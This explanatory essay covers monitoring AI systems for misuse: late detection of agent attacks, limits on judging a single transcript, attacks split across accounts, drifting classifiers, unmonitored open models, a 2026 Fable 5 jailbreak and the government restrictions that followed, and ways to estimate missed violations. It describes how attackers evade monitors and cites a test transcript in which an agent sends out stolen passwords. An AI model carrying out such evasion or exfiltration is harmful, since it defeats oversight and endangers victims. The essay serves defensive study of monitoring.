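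A monitor may recognise an agent's harmful behaviour too late to prevent the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a fake email to steal passwords, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. Most tests would count a flag at message 71 as a success, although the attacker would already have the passwords.

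The researchers counted a detection as successful only if the monitor's first flag came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the attack was complete. When a user had split a harmful task into steps, their best monitors distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but every monitor did poorly at flagging these attacks within that window. Some flags came before the agent had done anything wrong, and in a live service those would interrupt legitimate work.

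### Harm that no single conversation shows

Some conversations contain no evidence of a violation. A phone's owner and a thief might both write, "I'm locked out of this phone. How do I reset it?" Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a formula for the best that any monitor of a single transcript can do:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}$$

Accuracy here is the average of the share of violations the monitor catches and the share of harmless cases it lets through. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of harmful and harmless cases differ, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If owners and thieves write the same messages equally often, TV is 0, and even a perfect reasoner can't exceed 50% accuracy. If TV is 0.4, the limit is 70%.

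Xu also found that language models miss evidence that is present. In one test, an assistant had leaked data by putting an obviously wrong kind of value in a field, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program detected every case, but nine language models averaged 61%. In a follow-up, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 59% to 84%. This supports giving prompted classifiers specific instructions, but developers can write those only for problems they have thought of.

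More often, the evidence exists but is spread across several conversations. *Magnet* (2026) argues that developers should track what a user has gradually got the model to produce, rather than judge the user's apparent intent each time. It also warns that simple summaries can lose the relevant details among unrelated material. Summaries of a single account have the same weakness.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested cyberattacks split across accounts. A monitor that judged one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of them, although it caught nearly all attacks of an earlier kind that stayed in one conversation. The paper's alternative groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive and adds up weak signs of misuse. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model examines its conversations together.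 This method detected attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main tests used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, while a real service may have tens of thousands.

Even this method can't connect requests made to different companies. If someone uses Claude for one part of a project and ChatGPT for another, neither developer has the whole conversation history. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant misuse patterns it finds, but it may not recognise a pattern when it can see only part of it.

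Banned users can also return undetected, because a new account usually starts without the old one's history. OpenAI, for example, failed to recognise the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, but one spammer could have held hundreds of them. Grouping similar requests may help here too. Brown and colleagues found that their method also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same prompts across accounts.

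### Conditions that change after training

A classifier's training data goes out of date as policies and language change. Putting the current policy in a prompt handles policy changes, but the underlying model may still not recognize the latest slang.

A monitoring model can score well on tests that resemble its training data and still miss violations in other conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored almost perfectly on artificial conversations but only 0.695 on conversations written by people. Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 on the same human-written conversations, so such a large drop isn't inevitable.

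Attacks also change, and a monitor can miss kinds it wasn't trained on. In Google's tests, a simple linear probe missed 14% of ordinary short attacks. When Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreaks to the same requests, the probe missed 70%, because its training data included no examples of those jailbreaks. The probe Google selected missed very few of the jailbroken requests, although it hadn't trained on such examples either.

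### Traffic that the developer never receives

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and run it privately. The developer then gets no conversations to check and has no account to ban. It can publish a safety classifier for people to use with the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard, but it can't make them use it. When another company hosts an open model, any monitoring is up to that company.

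Undetected violations make a developer's own figures harder to interpret. A fall in detected malware requests could mean that criminals have given up, learned to avoid the classifier, or moved to an open model.

### The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5

A reported gap in a developer's safeguards can have consequences far beyond the request that exposed it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and the related, less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Soon afterwards, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

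On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

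Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It said every developer's safeguards had gaps of this kind. In later tests, it found that less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

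These tests are good evidence that the reported technique gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't show that all undiscovered techniques would be equally harmless, and the government may have worried more about those. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the concern, so outsiders can't easily judge the government's reasoning.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the suspension. In *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Johnson quotes Christopher Padilla,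 a former Commerce Department official, who said the administration's approach showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking."

Anthropic is drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal would rate a technique by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale could help a government distinguish a minor gap from an emergency, though the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

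### Estimating what was missed

A developer can count its flags and review them to find out how many were correct. To calculate what share of all violations it caught, it also needs to know how many it missed. It can estimate that number in several ways, each with a serious gap.

Random samples of unflagged traffic are in principle the fairest way to estimate how many violations go undetected, but they rarely contain one. If a sample of 10,000 exchanges contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. In the earlier example of 100 million exchanges, that rate would mean 30,000 missed violations, when the actual number was 100.

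Reviewers can improve their chances of finding missed violations by reading the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the million highest-scoring unflagged exchanges contain 80 of the 100 misses. A random sample of 10,000 of those exchanges would have about a 55% chance of including at least one miss. But this approach can't find violations that the classifier gave very low scores, and those may reveal more about its blind spots.

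A developer might be able to estimate how many violations go undetected by comparing two classifiers. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, of which a live classifier catches 900 and an offline one catches 800. If their mistakes are independent, both will catch about 720 of the same violations. The developer could then estimate the total as 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. Together the classifiers catch about 980, so about 20 go undetected.

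If the classifiers share blind spots, both might catch the same 780 violations instead. The same calculation then gives a total of about 923. Together they caught 920, so the developer would conclude that about three violations got past both, when the real number is 80. The more alike the classifiers are, the fewer missed violations the developer will estimate.

Gorbett and colleagues prove that agreement between two models can't put a useful upper limit on their shared mistakes unless somebody knows the right answers. But it can establish a minimum. If both models accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both must be wrong about one of them. In three sets of claims, 8% to 37% of what two models typically agreed on was false, but contradictions like this could prove only 2% to 11% false.

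Developers can also plant known violations in a test stream. If a classifier catches 180 of 200, its true detection rate for that kind of violation is probably between 85% and 94%. The test doesn't measure how well the classifier catches kinds of violations that nobody thought to plant. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results probably overstate real safety because attackers can always try something new.

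Reviewers can also miss a benchmark's flaws. Xu asked two leading language models to inspect an early version of the benchmark described above, and both approved all 40 of its scenarios. A simple statistical check then showed that the wrong value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have scored well by noticing that pattern. Correcting the flaw overturned three of the study's findings.

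Bounties and outside reports can reveal gaps that a developer didn't anticipate. After the June restrictions, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such reports show that a gap exists, but not how often anyone has exploited it. Reports from victims and security companies have a different bias, because they mostly concern harm that somebody noticed.

Developers can directly count violations their monitors missed by searching stored conversations for a newly discovered technique, but the count covers only that technique and only the period for which they have records. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish counts from such searches, or from random samples of unflagged traffic.

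### Whether raising the cost is enough

Anthropic replies that safeguards don't have to catch everything, as long as misuse is slow and difficult enough for monitoring to stop it. An attacker has to get past the model's refusals and the classifiers, and avoid a ban long enough to do harm.

Suppose each of an attacker's attempts has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the account banned instead. The attacker then has a one-in-six chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need six accounts on average. That is a minor nuisance if each account requires only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires a different person's passport. The system's strength can therefore depend as much on how well it recognises returning users as on its classifiers.

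Imperfect monitoring works best against misuse that has to be repeated. A spammer who needs 10,000 posts loses money if every hundred posts require a new account. Monitoring is less effective against someone seeking a biological weapon, who could need only one detailed answer and may be willing to spend months getting it. Evasion can also suddenly become easier. Expert testers may need many hours to find a technique for avoiding detection, but if one of them publishes it, the next person needs only minutes. The developer then has to notice and retrain its classifier before many others use the technique.

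If a criminal can get the same help from an open model running on their own computer, making Claude harder to misuse mostly changes which model they use. Strict monitoring protects the public most when the monitored model can do something dangerous that freely available models can't, and that advantage lasts only until an open model can do the same.
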